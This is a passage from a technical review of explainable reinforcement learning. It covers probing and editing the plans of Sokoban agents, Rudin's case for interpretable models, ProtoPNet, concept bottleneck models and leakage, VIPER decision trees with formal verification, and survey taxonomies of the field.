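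Probes on the agent's activations did far better than the baseline for both concepts in all three layers. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to a probe's input helped the baseline a lot but barely helped the probes on the agent's activations. The agent therefore seems to store its prediction for each square at that square.

When the decoded values are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grow forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several often grow at once. In some examples, the agent starts with a short, blocked route and replaces it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five moves, the decoded plans became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks. This improvement would have no obvious explanation if the agent were only following a fixed set of habits.

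### Changing the plan

The intervention experiments go further than the AlphaZero probes by changing the agent's activations. Each probe in these experiments has a weight vector for each value of a concept. To make the agent represent a square as "left", for example, Bush and colleagues added the vector for "left" to the activations at that square.

They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long route. They then added the vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table shows the success rates over 200 levels of each type, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

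| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is stronger evidence of planning than a probe can give, because if the vector only correlated with the agent's route, there would be no reason to expect that adding it would make the agent follow a new one. The change also had to redirect the agent over a whole level while still letting it solve the puzzle. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the decoded plan changes along with the behaviour, and arrows appear along unedited parts of the long route.

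"Never" might act as a simple warning to keep off a square, which would divert the agent without any plan. Random vectors also worked sometimes, with widely varying success rates, so crude interference can be enough. This explanation is somewhat plausible for the box routes in layer 1, but it does not easily explain the growth of new routes or the improvement with extra time. Planning also fits a result from the first 50 million steps of training, when the agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once probes could decode both concepts well.

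The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker because it consists mainly of selected examples. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in an agent with a different architecture and in one that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

### How the network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan of another DRC Sokoban agent without probes. Each of the agent's three layers keeps 32 activations, called channels, for every square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 "path channels", many of which stand for a single direction. If a "box right" channel is active at a square, the agent expects to push a box right from there. They could not interpret 21 of the other channels.

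Bush and colleagues had added information to the network. Taufeeque and colleagues also removed information, by erasing what chosen channels carried over from the previous step.

| Channels erased | Drop in levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

Adding a vector shows that a representation can change an agent's behavior, and erasing the representation shows that the agent normally depends on it. Together, the two studies are good evidence that DRC agents use their plans, although the studies examined different networks.

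Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to make the agent take a different action at single moments in ordinary levels. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, slightly better than using a probe's vectors (82.5%). For the agent's own movement, editing the channels worked 53.2% of the time and using the probe's vectors only 20.7%. Bush and colleagues achieved 90% or more for the agent's route, but the tests are not comparable because Taufeeque and colleagues included moments when the agent was pushing a box, when the channels for its own movement have no effect.

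The weights between the channels show how the agent makes its plan:

1. Some weights detect boxes, targets and the agent, and activate path channels beside them.
2. Others copy an active "right" signal one square further to the right, or one square back, so routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Weaker weights allow a route to turn, so the agent prefers to continue straight.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a route from growing through them.
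4. The same copying weights carry these negative values back along a blocked route. This erases its last few steps and lets another route develop.
5. Where routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The second step amounts to part of a world model, because the weights encode how each push changes a box's position. The fourth step gives a mechanism for the changes of plan that Bush and colleagues had seen in examples. The researchers found similar path channels and copying weights in four other networks trained from different random starts.

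They also used this account to predict the effect of changing the weights. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger boards its routes faded before they were complete. Strengthening the copying weights by a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 level. This result covers only one level, but it would be hard to choose that change from a heat map or a probe score.

Sokoban may be an unusually easy case for finding plans, because the agent's memory has the same layout as the board and a plan can be a set of arrows on squares. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that agents with memory show planning-like behaviour when they search for food and avoid predators in a more open world, where a plan has no such obvious form.

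### TCAV scores and sparse autoencoders on agents

We know of no study that reports TCAV scores for an agent trained by reinforcement learning. McGrath and colleagues took the idea of a concept vector from Kim and colleagues, but reported how accurately they could read each concept, not how sensitive the output was to it. TCAV scores for an agent could also be misleading. Suppose "ball falling to the left" raises the Breakout network's scores for "left" and "right" equally. Both actions could then get the maximum TCAV score, although the concept doesn't affect the choice between them. Applying TCAV to the difference between the two action scores would avoid this.

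Sparse autoencoders, which look for directions in activations without being given concepts, have begun to appear in work on agents. We know of four such studies from 2025 and 2026:

- *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) trains one on a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's actions, in order to detect and explain failures.
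- *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses them to compare what different robot policies represent, keeping only the k strongest features at each time step.
- *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies one to the internal states of a game-playing agent as it makes decisions.
- Tas and Wagner (2025) combined them with probes to interpret or control the motion of a self-driving car, according to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026).

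Policies for robots and cars often learn by imitating demonstrations, so this work may say little about what reinforcement learning in particular produces.

The GOHR study's autoencoder shows a difficulty in adapting the method to agents. Its encoder turns an internal state h into a list of features z, and training minimises

‖reconstructed h − h‖² + β Σ|zᵢ| + α ‖predicted action scores − actual action scores‖²

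The first two terms are standard and reward accurate reconstruction from few active features. The third rewards features from which a linear layer can predict the agent's action scores, which makes the features more likely to relate to behaviour. But because the autoencoder was trained to find such features, a feature's ability to predict an action is weak evidence that the agent uses it. As in Sokoban, a better test would be to change the feature inside the agent and see whether the agent's actions change as the feature's name suggests.

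## Models and policies that are interpretable by design

Attribution scores, influence scores and concept vectors all explain networks that nobody built to be readable. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people should not rely on such explanations for decisions about matters like bail or medical treatment. The argument has three premises:

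1. A post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model it explains.
2. An unfaithful explanation is dangerous when the stakes are high.
3. A readable model is often as accurate as an opaque one.

Rudin concludes that people should look for an interpretable model first. She suggests a possible rule for some high-stakes decisions, under which nobody may deploy an opaque model if an equally accurate interpretable one exists.

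### Must a post hoc explanation be wrong?

Rudin supports the first premise by arguing that an explanation that matched everything a model computes would be equal to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell which cases it gets wrong.

A surrogate may predict a model's outputs well but misrepresent how the model produces them. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Their model depended on race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin points out that the COMPAS scores may instead depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

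This argument works against surrogates, which are what Rudin means by explanations, but many post hoc methods do not imitate a model. An input gradient is exactly the rate at which the output changes with the input, and the effect of erasing a Sokoban agent's path channels is measured on the agent itself. Rudin objects that these methods leave out too much. A saliency map may show which part of an image a network uses but not how the network uses it, and the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" can look almost the same on one photograph of a dog.

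A faithful explanation of one decision can also be smaller than the model. Rudin gives the example of a loan model with hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough to refuse a loan. A rejected applicant needs to see only the rule that applied, which is a complete reason for the refusal. Canizales and colleagues try to find similar reasons in deep networks by looking for the minimal sets of concepts, although this depends on erasing concepts cleanly.

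### How much harm does an unfaithful explanation do?

COMPAS requires more than 130 inputs. If the people who enter them make a mistake in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. Rudin argues that adding an explanation makes such a system harder to check, because there are two models to debug instead of one. If the model were readable, a judge could also see immediately that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime.

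People who provide explanations may also have reasons to mislead. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that local explanations are so ambiguous that a company could choose the ones that suit it without anyone noticing.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning. They cite an experiment in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the system's predictions alone. The maps made them more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. Hatherley and colleagues add that people rely on human experts even though the experts' explanations often don't describe how they reached a judgement. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024)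 similarly treats local explanations as tools that add to an understanding of the whole model.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Hatherley and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations made people rely too much on automated advice, or made their decisions worse. A hospital would therefore have to test how explanations affect decisions in each use. A defendant who wants to challenge a decision needs to know the actual reason for it, so even a reliable gain in accuracy would not be enough.

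Readable models do not always help people catch errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people saw models that made identical predictions but differed in how many features they used and whether their workings were visible. People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its outputs. But they were no better at following its advice when that was beneficial, and transparency made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because it gave them too much to take in.

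### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin's main example for the third premise is a list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

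On data from Broward County in Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS found it by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. CORELS found the best possible list in under a minute.

This comparison is a good reason to replace COMPAS, but it provides little evidence about deep learning. As Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and it would probably be readable if its owner published it.

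Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. For a given dataset, the **Rashomon set** contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. But this argument doesn't prove that such a model exists or provide a way to find one, and Rudin acknowledges that the search can be very hard.

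The claim is most convincing for data whose features are meaningful on their own, such as age or number of arrests. A single pixel in a Breakout frame is not, so three short rules about pixels could not locate the ball. For images, Rudin claims only that researchers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

### When is a decision tree readable?

A decision tree is a series of questions about the input, such as "is the ball left of the paddle?", in which each answer leads to another question or to an output. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents a tree with 9,757 nodes that controls a simulated running robot. If this tree is balanced, a person can trace any one decision through 12 or 13 questions. To know how the robot behaves in general, the person would have to keep track of nearly 4,900 endpoints,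 but Rudin cites research suggesting that people can hold about seven items in mind at once.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore calls such trees explainable but not interpretable. A person can always list the tests that led to an action, but could not carry out the tree's computation unaided. Small trees can also be unreadable if their features have no meaning, as in Qian and Zhao's Atari trees, where the features are unnamed.

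### Classifying by resemblance: ProtoPNet

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, wanted an image classifier to work somewhat like a birdwatcher who says that a bird's head looks like a typical sparrow's. Their network, ProtoPNet, classifies a photograph in three steps:

1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each containing a list of at least 128 numbers.
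2. The network compares every cell with each prototype, which is a list of the same length. If d is the distance between them, the similarity is log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)], where ε is a small constant. Each prototype keeps only its highest similarity to any cell.
3. The score for each species is a weighted sum of these similarities.

If ε is 0.0001, for example, a perfect match scores 9.2 and a cell with d² = 1 scores 0.7. In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, one prototype matched the bird's head with a score of 6.5 and another matched its wing with 4.4.

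Training also has three stages. In the first, the network learns its convolutional layers and ten prototypes for each species. The loss is lower when an image has a cell close to a prototype of its own species and no cells close to prototypes of other species. The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of the same species, so that a person can look at the corresponding patch. The third adjusts the final layer's weights and pushes those between a prototype and other species towards zero. This discourages reasoning of the form "it is a crow because it doesn't look like a sparrow".

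The table gives accuracy on cropped photographs of 200 bird species.

| Base network | With prototypes | Without prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

Adding prototypes raised the accuracy of two networks and lowered that of the others by up to 3.5 percentage points. Summing the scores of three ProtoPNets gave 84.8% accuracy, close to the best results at the time, but a reader would then have 30 prototypes per species to consider. On uncropped photographs, three combined networks reached 80.8%, compared with 86.5% for the best competitor that Chen and colleagues list.

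The weighted sum in ProtoPNet is easy to read, but the layers that compute the similarities are as opaque as those of any other network. A person can see that two heads matched without knowing whether the network compared their colour, their shape or something else. A cell can also contain information from outside the patch shown to the user. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) explains the prototypes with an additional method. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, instead changed the network so that several patches illustrate each prototype. If all the patches are the same shade of blue, the prototype probably represents that colour. Accuracy was similar to that of the original design.

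### Predicting concepts first

In a concept bottleneck model, a first network g predicts named concepts from the input x, and a second network f predicts the label from those concepts alone. The output is f(g(x)). Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three ways of training the two parts:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to predict the label from the true concepts.
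- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- **Joint:** both learn together, minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss.

They tested these models on knee X-rays, with 10 concepts such as bone spurs, and on bird photographs, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Model | Error in arthritis grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Birds misclassified |
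|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did slightly better than the standard network on X-rays but worse on birds. It also predicted concepts better than a linear probe on the standard network. On birds, it got about 3% of the concepts wrong, while the probe got 9% wrong. This suggests that when researchers know which concepts matter, it is better to train a network on them than to look for them afterwards.

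A user who disagrees with a predicted concept can change it and see how the label changes. Correcting two concepts on each X-ray reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But when Koh and colleagues gave the concepts too little weight in joint training, correcting them made the predictions slightly worse.

The bird results probably overstate the benefit of corrections. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, so a correction supplied information about the species, not just the photograph. They acknowledge that this makes their results optimistic.

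### What leaks through the bottleneck

The concept scores in a bottleneck model can carry information that the concepts' names do not suggest, which is called **leakage**. For example, suppose the score for "black wings" is 0.95 for crows and 0.85 for ravens. Both scores mean "yes", so the named concept can't separate the two species, but f can use the difference between the scores to tell them apart. Formally, a concept's score leaks if it contains more information about the label than the true concept does.

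Leakage doesn't reduce accuracy, so it can be hard to notice. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures it by training simple classifiers to predict the label from only the concepts least related to it. If the classifiers are more accurate with the model's concept scores than with the true concepts, the scores contain extra information.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels between images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or its class, so high accuracy would mean that class information is leaking through in some other way. The paper also replaces the model's concept predictions with the true values and treats a fall in accuracy as a sign of leakage. Its own model showed no leakage on these tests, but a label-free bottleneck, which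 does not need human concept labels, leaked strongly.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because people can rarely list every concept a task requires. In one experiment, bird classifiers had labels for only 22 concepts. A model designed to avoid leakage identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time, while a model with 500 unnamed activations beside the concepts did so 73.3% of the time. The second model predicted the concepts almost as well, and user corrections improved its answers. To achieve this, training also penalized wrong answers when every concept was set to its true value.

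Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species. The two models shared 4.31 of them on average, about as many as two non-leaky models with different random seeds (4.45). This suggests that the leaky model used the named concepts in the usual way, but it doesn't show how much they mattered. Hundreds of smaller weights can add up, and the gain of 26 percentage points means unnamed information must have determined many predictions.

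Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions either. But an incomplete list only fails to explain the correct label fully, and it still explains the model's answer. If a non-leaky model misidentifies a bird because it lacks a concept, the concepts it has still account for the mistake. The experiment is therefore evidence against Rudin's third premise in cases like this one, where the fully readable bottleneck was much less accurate.

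Researchers have faced the same difficulty in making language models readable. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen et al., 2025) presented text classifiers that were competitive with opaque ones. To generate text, however, its model needs unnamed units alongside the concepts, because a list of concepts cannot determine the next word. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) instead forced most of a network's weights to be zero. The researchers could then trace how small models performed simple tasks, but they found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and large language models have billions.

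### Is the readable policy the one in control?

Saulières separates policies that an agent learns directly in a readable form from surrogates that imitate an opaque policy. A decision tree can be either. If it controls the paddle in Breakout, its rules are the reasons for its moves. If it only explains a network that controls the paddle, the explanation depends on the tree's fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the network.

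How much fidelity is enough depends on the question:

- **Why did the agent make this move?** The tree must choose the same action in this state, and must respond to changes as the network does. If the tree's reason for moving left is that the ball is on the left, putting the ball on the right should change the network's move too.
- **How does the agent behave in general?** The two must agree throughout the states the agent visits. At fifteen choices a second, even 99% agreement means a different move about every seven seconds, and each one can lead to a different game.
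- **Is the agent safe?** A proof about the tree holds for the network only if they agree in every state that the proof covers.

The average rate at which two policies agree can be misleading, because some mistakes matter more than others. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which always moving left matches the best policy at every step but one and earns nothing, while always moving right matches it at only one step and earns nearly the maximum reward. A high game score doesn't show that a tree is faithful to the original agent either. Qian and Zhao's RoadRunner tree played well but often disagreed with the agent.

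### VIPER: learning a tree from a network

Bastani and colleagues' method, VIPER, trains a decision tree to imitate a network while concentrating on the states where mistakes are costly:

1. Let the network play, and record its action in each state.
2. Give each recorded state a weight of V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), the return that the agent would lose by taking the worst action there.
3. Draw a new sample of states in proportion to these weights, and fit a tree to it.
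4. Let the tree play, ask the network what it would have done in each state, and add these answers to the data.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the tree that performs best.

The fourth step matters because a tree's mistakes can take it to states that the network never visits. The weights are similar to the importance measure that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. Suppose the three actions in Pong have values of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.88 when the ball is far away, but 0.90, 0.10 and −0.90 when the agent is about to miss the ball. The weights are then 0.02 and 1.8, so VIPER samples the second state 90 times as often.

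| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) | 3 | 200 (maximum) | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 (maximum) | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 (maximum) | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (the running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Without the weights, the tree needed 7,967 nodes to get a perfect score at Atari Pong. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to several agents acting together.

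The tree in the Atari result received the position and speed of the ball and paddle, whereas the network worked from images, which makes the result less impressive. To play from images, the tree needs a separate component to extract these values. Later methods often use another deep network for this, which is itself opaque.

**Verification.** Trees are also easier to check with formal proofs. In simplified Pong, both the game and the tree follow simple linear rules within each region of the state space, so Bastani and colleagues could use a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to determine whether the agent could ever miss the ball. The solver found a case near the edge of the screen where the paddle moved back and forth and missed, even though the tree had perfect results in 50 test games. They repaired the tree by adding one node at the top, and the solver then proved that the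 repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

The original network did not make the same mistake, so someone using the tree to explain the network would have predicted a failure that didn't occur. But Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network had other failures.

They also measured how far a state in Atari Pong could change before the agent chose a different action. For the tree, this took less than three seconds per state. A tool for verifying networks took 12 to 649 seconds on four states and did not finish the fifth within an hour.

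### Programs and prototypes as policies

A policy can also be a short program, such as "while the ball is left of the paddle, move left". Programs can use loops and calculations that would take many nodes in a tree, but there are so many possible programs that finding a good one is hard. Bastani and colleagues report that early programs built by imitation did worse than networks even at cart-pole. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, methods that learn readable policies without imitating a network often need people to design building blocks first.

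*Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) applied an idea like ProtoPNet's to agents. Its method, PW-Net, keeps the part of a trained agent that turns a state into activations, but chooses actions by comparing these activations with prototypes that people selected. A driving agent might steer left because the road resembles a chosen example of a left bend. The new agents performed about as well as the originals, and in a user study, people were better at judging when to trust them. As with ProtoPNet, people can see which example matched but not how the network measured the resemblance.

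### Concept policies

*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) builds policies with concept bottlenecks for a game of tag in which one team defends a goal from another. The concepts include the attackers' strategy and positions, and whether an attacker is close enough to tag. A "hard" policy chooses actions from the concepts alone, while a "soft" policy has fewer concepts but also receives information not tied to a named concept. The table gives the defenders' win rates.

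| Setting | Opaque policy | Soft | Hard | Hard, with concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 19% | 51% | 83% | 84% |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 16% | 55% | 74% | 80% |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 31% | 32% | 78% | 86% |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 35% | 10% | 25% | 95% |

The concept predictions became inaccurate outside the simulator, on real robots, but the policy worked well once these were corrected. Corrections did not help the soft policy, which won no games with them, because it used unnamed information that nobody could correct. These results come from only 20 games per policy.

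The results do not show that readable policies are generally better than opaque ones. The opaque policy was weak and often drove in circles while trying to tag, and the concept policies had extra help from labels designed for this game. Without concepts for the attackers' position and direction, the hard policy's win rate with two players per team fell to 23%.

People can read the concepts in these policies, but not the layers that turn them into actions. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore changed the concepts to see how the agents' actions would change. Changing a defender's concepts to indicate that an attacker was within range made it much more likely to try to tag, and changing the team's concepts to indicate that the attackers would go left made the defenders move that way. This is good evidence that the policy used the concepts as their names suggest, although it does not rule out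 leakage.

SCoBots, which Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues introduced in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), also use relations between objects, such as the distance from the ball to the paddle. They helped the researchers discover that a Pong agent was relying on its opponent's paddle instead of the ball. That strategy works because the built-in opponent usually keeps its paddle level with the ball, but it would fail against an opponent that played differently. The researchers could then correct this by changing which concepts the agent used.

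Concept policies need many labels, because an agent keeps reaching new states as it learns. LICORICE (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of labels by alternating between learning concepts and learning to act, and by collecting labels only for the most informative states. It needed at most 500 labels in three environments and at most 5,000 in two harder ones, without reducing performance.

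### Do readable policies still earn less?

VIPER's trees matched their networks on three tasks and scored about 4% less on half-cheetah. More recent work also finds that the performance gap varies by task. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) turned networks into several kinds of small programs. They found that more interpretable policies did not necessarily perform worse and sometimes performed better, but no kind of program gave the best balance between interpretability and performance on every task. Qian and Zhao's Atari results were similarly mixed.

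Readable policies therefore seem to lose little performance on fairly simple tasks when someone supplies useful objects or concepts. The evidence is much weaker when an agent works from raw images, since a separate network often does the hardest part of the task. None of these studies tests a readable policy on anything as difficult as chess at AlphaZero's level, where a program short enough to read might not exist.

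## Where explanations of reinforcement-learning agents fit

A decision tree that controls the paddle in Breakout explains both each move and the whole policy. Surveys of explainable reinforcement learning put such a method in different categories because they divide the field by different criteria.

### Five ways to divide the field

Puiutta and Veith's 2020 survey sorts explanations by scope (local or global) and timing (intrinsic or post hoc), two distinctions that are also common for classifiers. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that such general schemes ignore rewards and other features specific to agents.

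Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (a different survey from Saulières's, despite the title), start from the agent. They have three categories:

- **Feature importance:** what in the current state led to this action.
- **Learning process and environment:** which past experiences, or which parts of the environment such as its rewards, led to the current behaviour.
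- **Policy level:** how the agent behaves in the long run.

Qing and colleagues complain that these categories overlap. Milani and colleagues place readable policies under feature importance, but a policy written as a program also describes long-term behaviour. The distinction between the other two categories is also unclear. Milani and colleagues describe HIGHLIGHTS as summarising an agent through its training experience, although its clips come from play after training.

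Dazeley and colleagues (2023) borrow a framework from psychology about how people explain behaviour. It covers an agent's perceptions, actions, goals, expectations and dispositions. Qing and colleagues call it clear and rigorous, but note that existing methods cover only a much simpler version with two categories, how perception affects actions and outcomes and how the choice of action affects the outcome.

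Qing and colleagues sort methods by whether they explain the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task. To avoid overlap, they put each method only in the category that matches its main aim. This makes the classification consistent, but it lists a policy written as a program under one category even though such a policy explains two of these.

Saulières classifies methods by what they explain (an action, a sequence of actions or a policy) and how they explain it. The first criterion roughly corresponds to scope, with sequences added between single actions and whole policies, and the second includes timing. The table compares this scheme with that of Milani and colleagues.

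| Method | Milani and colleagues | Saulières |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree learned directly | Feature importance | Policy |
| Influential transitions (Gottesman and colleagues) | Learning process and environment | Policy |
| Scores for the time steps of an episode | Learning process and environment | Sequence |
| Reward decomposition | Learning process and environment | Action |
| Counterfactual states | Feature importance | Action |

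Saulières's scheme seems the most useful for someone with a question about an agent, because they can usually tell whether the question is about one move, one game or the agent in general.

### What researchers have worked on

Saulières's survey appeared in October 2026 and covers more than 250 papers, but the selection stops at 2024. A paper can count under more than one heading.

| What the method explains | Works | Main groups |
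|---|---|---|
| Policy | 176 | 88 readable policies, 49 readable environments, 29 summaries, 10 visual analyses |
| Action | 90 | 54 on feature importance, 31 on expected outcomes |
| Sequence | 13 | 6 counterfactual sequences, 4 on important moments, 3 readable environments |

Of the 54 works on feature importance, 32 use saliency maps. Fifteen of these rely on attention, 10 on perturbing the image and 7 on gradients. Another 15 of the 54 use SHAP or LIME. The 88 readable policies consist of 54 that agents learned directly and 34 surrogates, about half of which are decision trees.

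Saulières suggests that sequences get so little attention because the field took its methods from classifiers, where there is only a decision or a whole model to explain. That is plausible. The lack of attention is unfortunate because delayed effects are much of what makes agents hard to understand.

The counts measure research activity, not success. They also include some directly learned policies that were not meant as explanations, such as 8 of the 20 hierarchical ones (which split a task into subtasks) and 4 of the 10 decision trees. The "readable environment" papers make the states, rewards or dynamics easier to understand, for example by writing the reward function as a tree. This can show what an agent had to learn, but it doesn't show what the agent learned.

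Only 55 of the 238 papers that fall squarely within the field compare their method with another explanation method for agents. The number that include a user study is also 55. There are a few dedicated comparisons:

- XRL-Bench (Xiong and colleagues, 2024) provides environments and feature-importance methods, and measures fidelity, stability and computing time.
- Pocius and colleagues (2019) propose three tasks in the strategy game StarCraft II for assessing explanations.
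- Wäldchen and colleagues (2022) let an agent play Connect Four while seeing only the squares that an attribution method marks as important, and count its wins.
- Pierson and colleagues (2024) ran a user study of HIGHLIGHTS clips, graphs of the agent's behaviour, and combinations of each with saliency maps.

The first and third compare methods within one family, which is easier than comparing across families. A heat map and a list of past games explain different things, so no single fidelity score can rank them. A user study can compare how much they help people, but not how faithful they are.

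### Influence and concepts have no category

Saulières's scheme has no category for influence. Saulières groups Gottesman and colleagues' influential transitions with HIGHLIGHTS, under policy summaries. This is odd, because HIGHLIGHTS does not trace influence, and Gottesman and colleagues explain an estimate of a policy's value, not the policy. Milani and colleagues' scheme is better here because it has a subcategory for identifying training points, though it contains only two papers.

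Saulières has no category for concept probing either, and cites neither TCAV nor McGrath and colleagues' study of AlphaZero, although both appeared before the cutoff. The nearest group is "latent space visualization", with three works. In one, Zahavy and colleagues (2016) mapped an Atari network's activations in two dimensions and used hand-made features, such as the agent's position, to interpret the clusters. This resembles concept work, but a cluster that people can name need not affect the agent's actions. Saulières also files Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun study under gradient saliency maps, although the study attributes outputs to features inside the network.

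The 2024 cutoff explains some of the gaps, since the Sokoban experiments and most of the work on influence in online training came later. But they would still need a new category, because "what" and "how" do not distinguish a cause in the training data from a cause in the current state.

The table below therefore combines Saulières's three targets with the four families. The ratings are our own, based on the experiments in the earlier sections.

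| Family | One action | A sequence | The policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Many methods; good evidence of what the output depends on, weak evidence of why | A few methods score time steps; little testing | Some methods; exact scores only for small problems |
| Training examples | A few methods; strong for a small agent under replay, weak for large networks | None that we know of | A few methods; fair evidence for groups of records, weak for single ones |
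| Concepts | Strong in Sokoban, where editing activations changes moves | Strong in Sokoban, where it redirects whole routes | Good evidence that AlphaZero represents chess concepts, little that it uses them |
| Interpretable by design | Strong if the readable model is in control and its features mean something | Possible by following the rules, but only with a model of the environment | Many methods; strong on simple tasks, weak when agents work from images |

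EDGE, the first entry under sequences, learns to predict the final reward of an episode and scores each time step, for example to find the moments that lost a game of Pong. This is feature attribution if we treat the whole episode as the input. But the scores explain the model that predicts the reward, and the agent may have chosen its actions for other reasons.

### Explaining an action by what it leads to

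A natural explanation of a Breakout agent's move is "It moved left because otherwise it would have missed the ball." This explains the move by what would have happened otherwise, rather than by a pixel, a past game, a concept or a rule. Saulières calls such explanations expected outcomes and counts 31 works on them. About half of these works describe future states, and most of the others describe rewards.

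In Cruz and colleagues (2019), an agent records its transitions during training and uses them to estimate the probability of reaching the goal and the number of steps needed. An explanation might be that moving left succeeds 85% of the time and moving right 38%. Yau and colleagues (2020) learn a map of the states an agent is heading for, such as the squares a taxi will cross to reach its passenger. Other researchers build causal models of how actions change features of the state. A method by Saulières and colleagues (2023) shows the best, worst and most likely futures after an action.

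These answers can be true without giving the agent's reason for acting. The Breakout network makes no explicit forecast of where the ball will go. A simulator could show that moving right would miss the ball, but that would also be true if the agent had moved left at random. Milani and colleagues similarly warn that users may read a causal relationship into an explanation that shows only a correlation.

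### Splitting the reward

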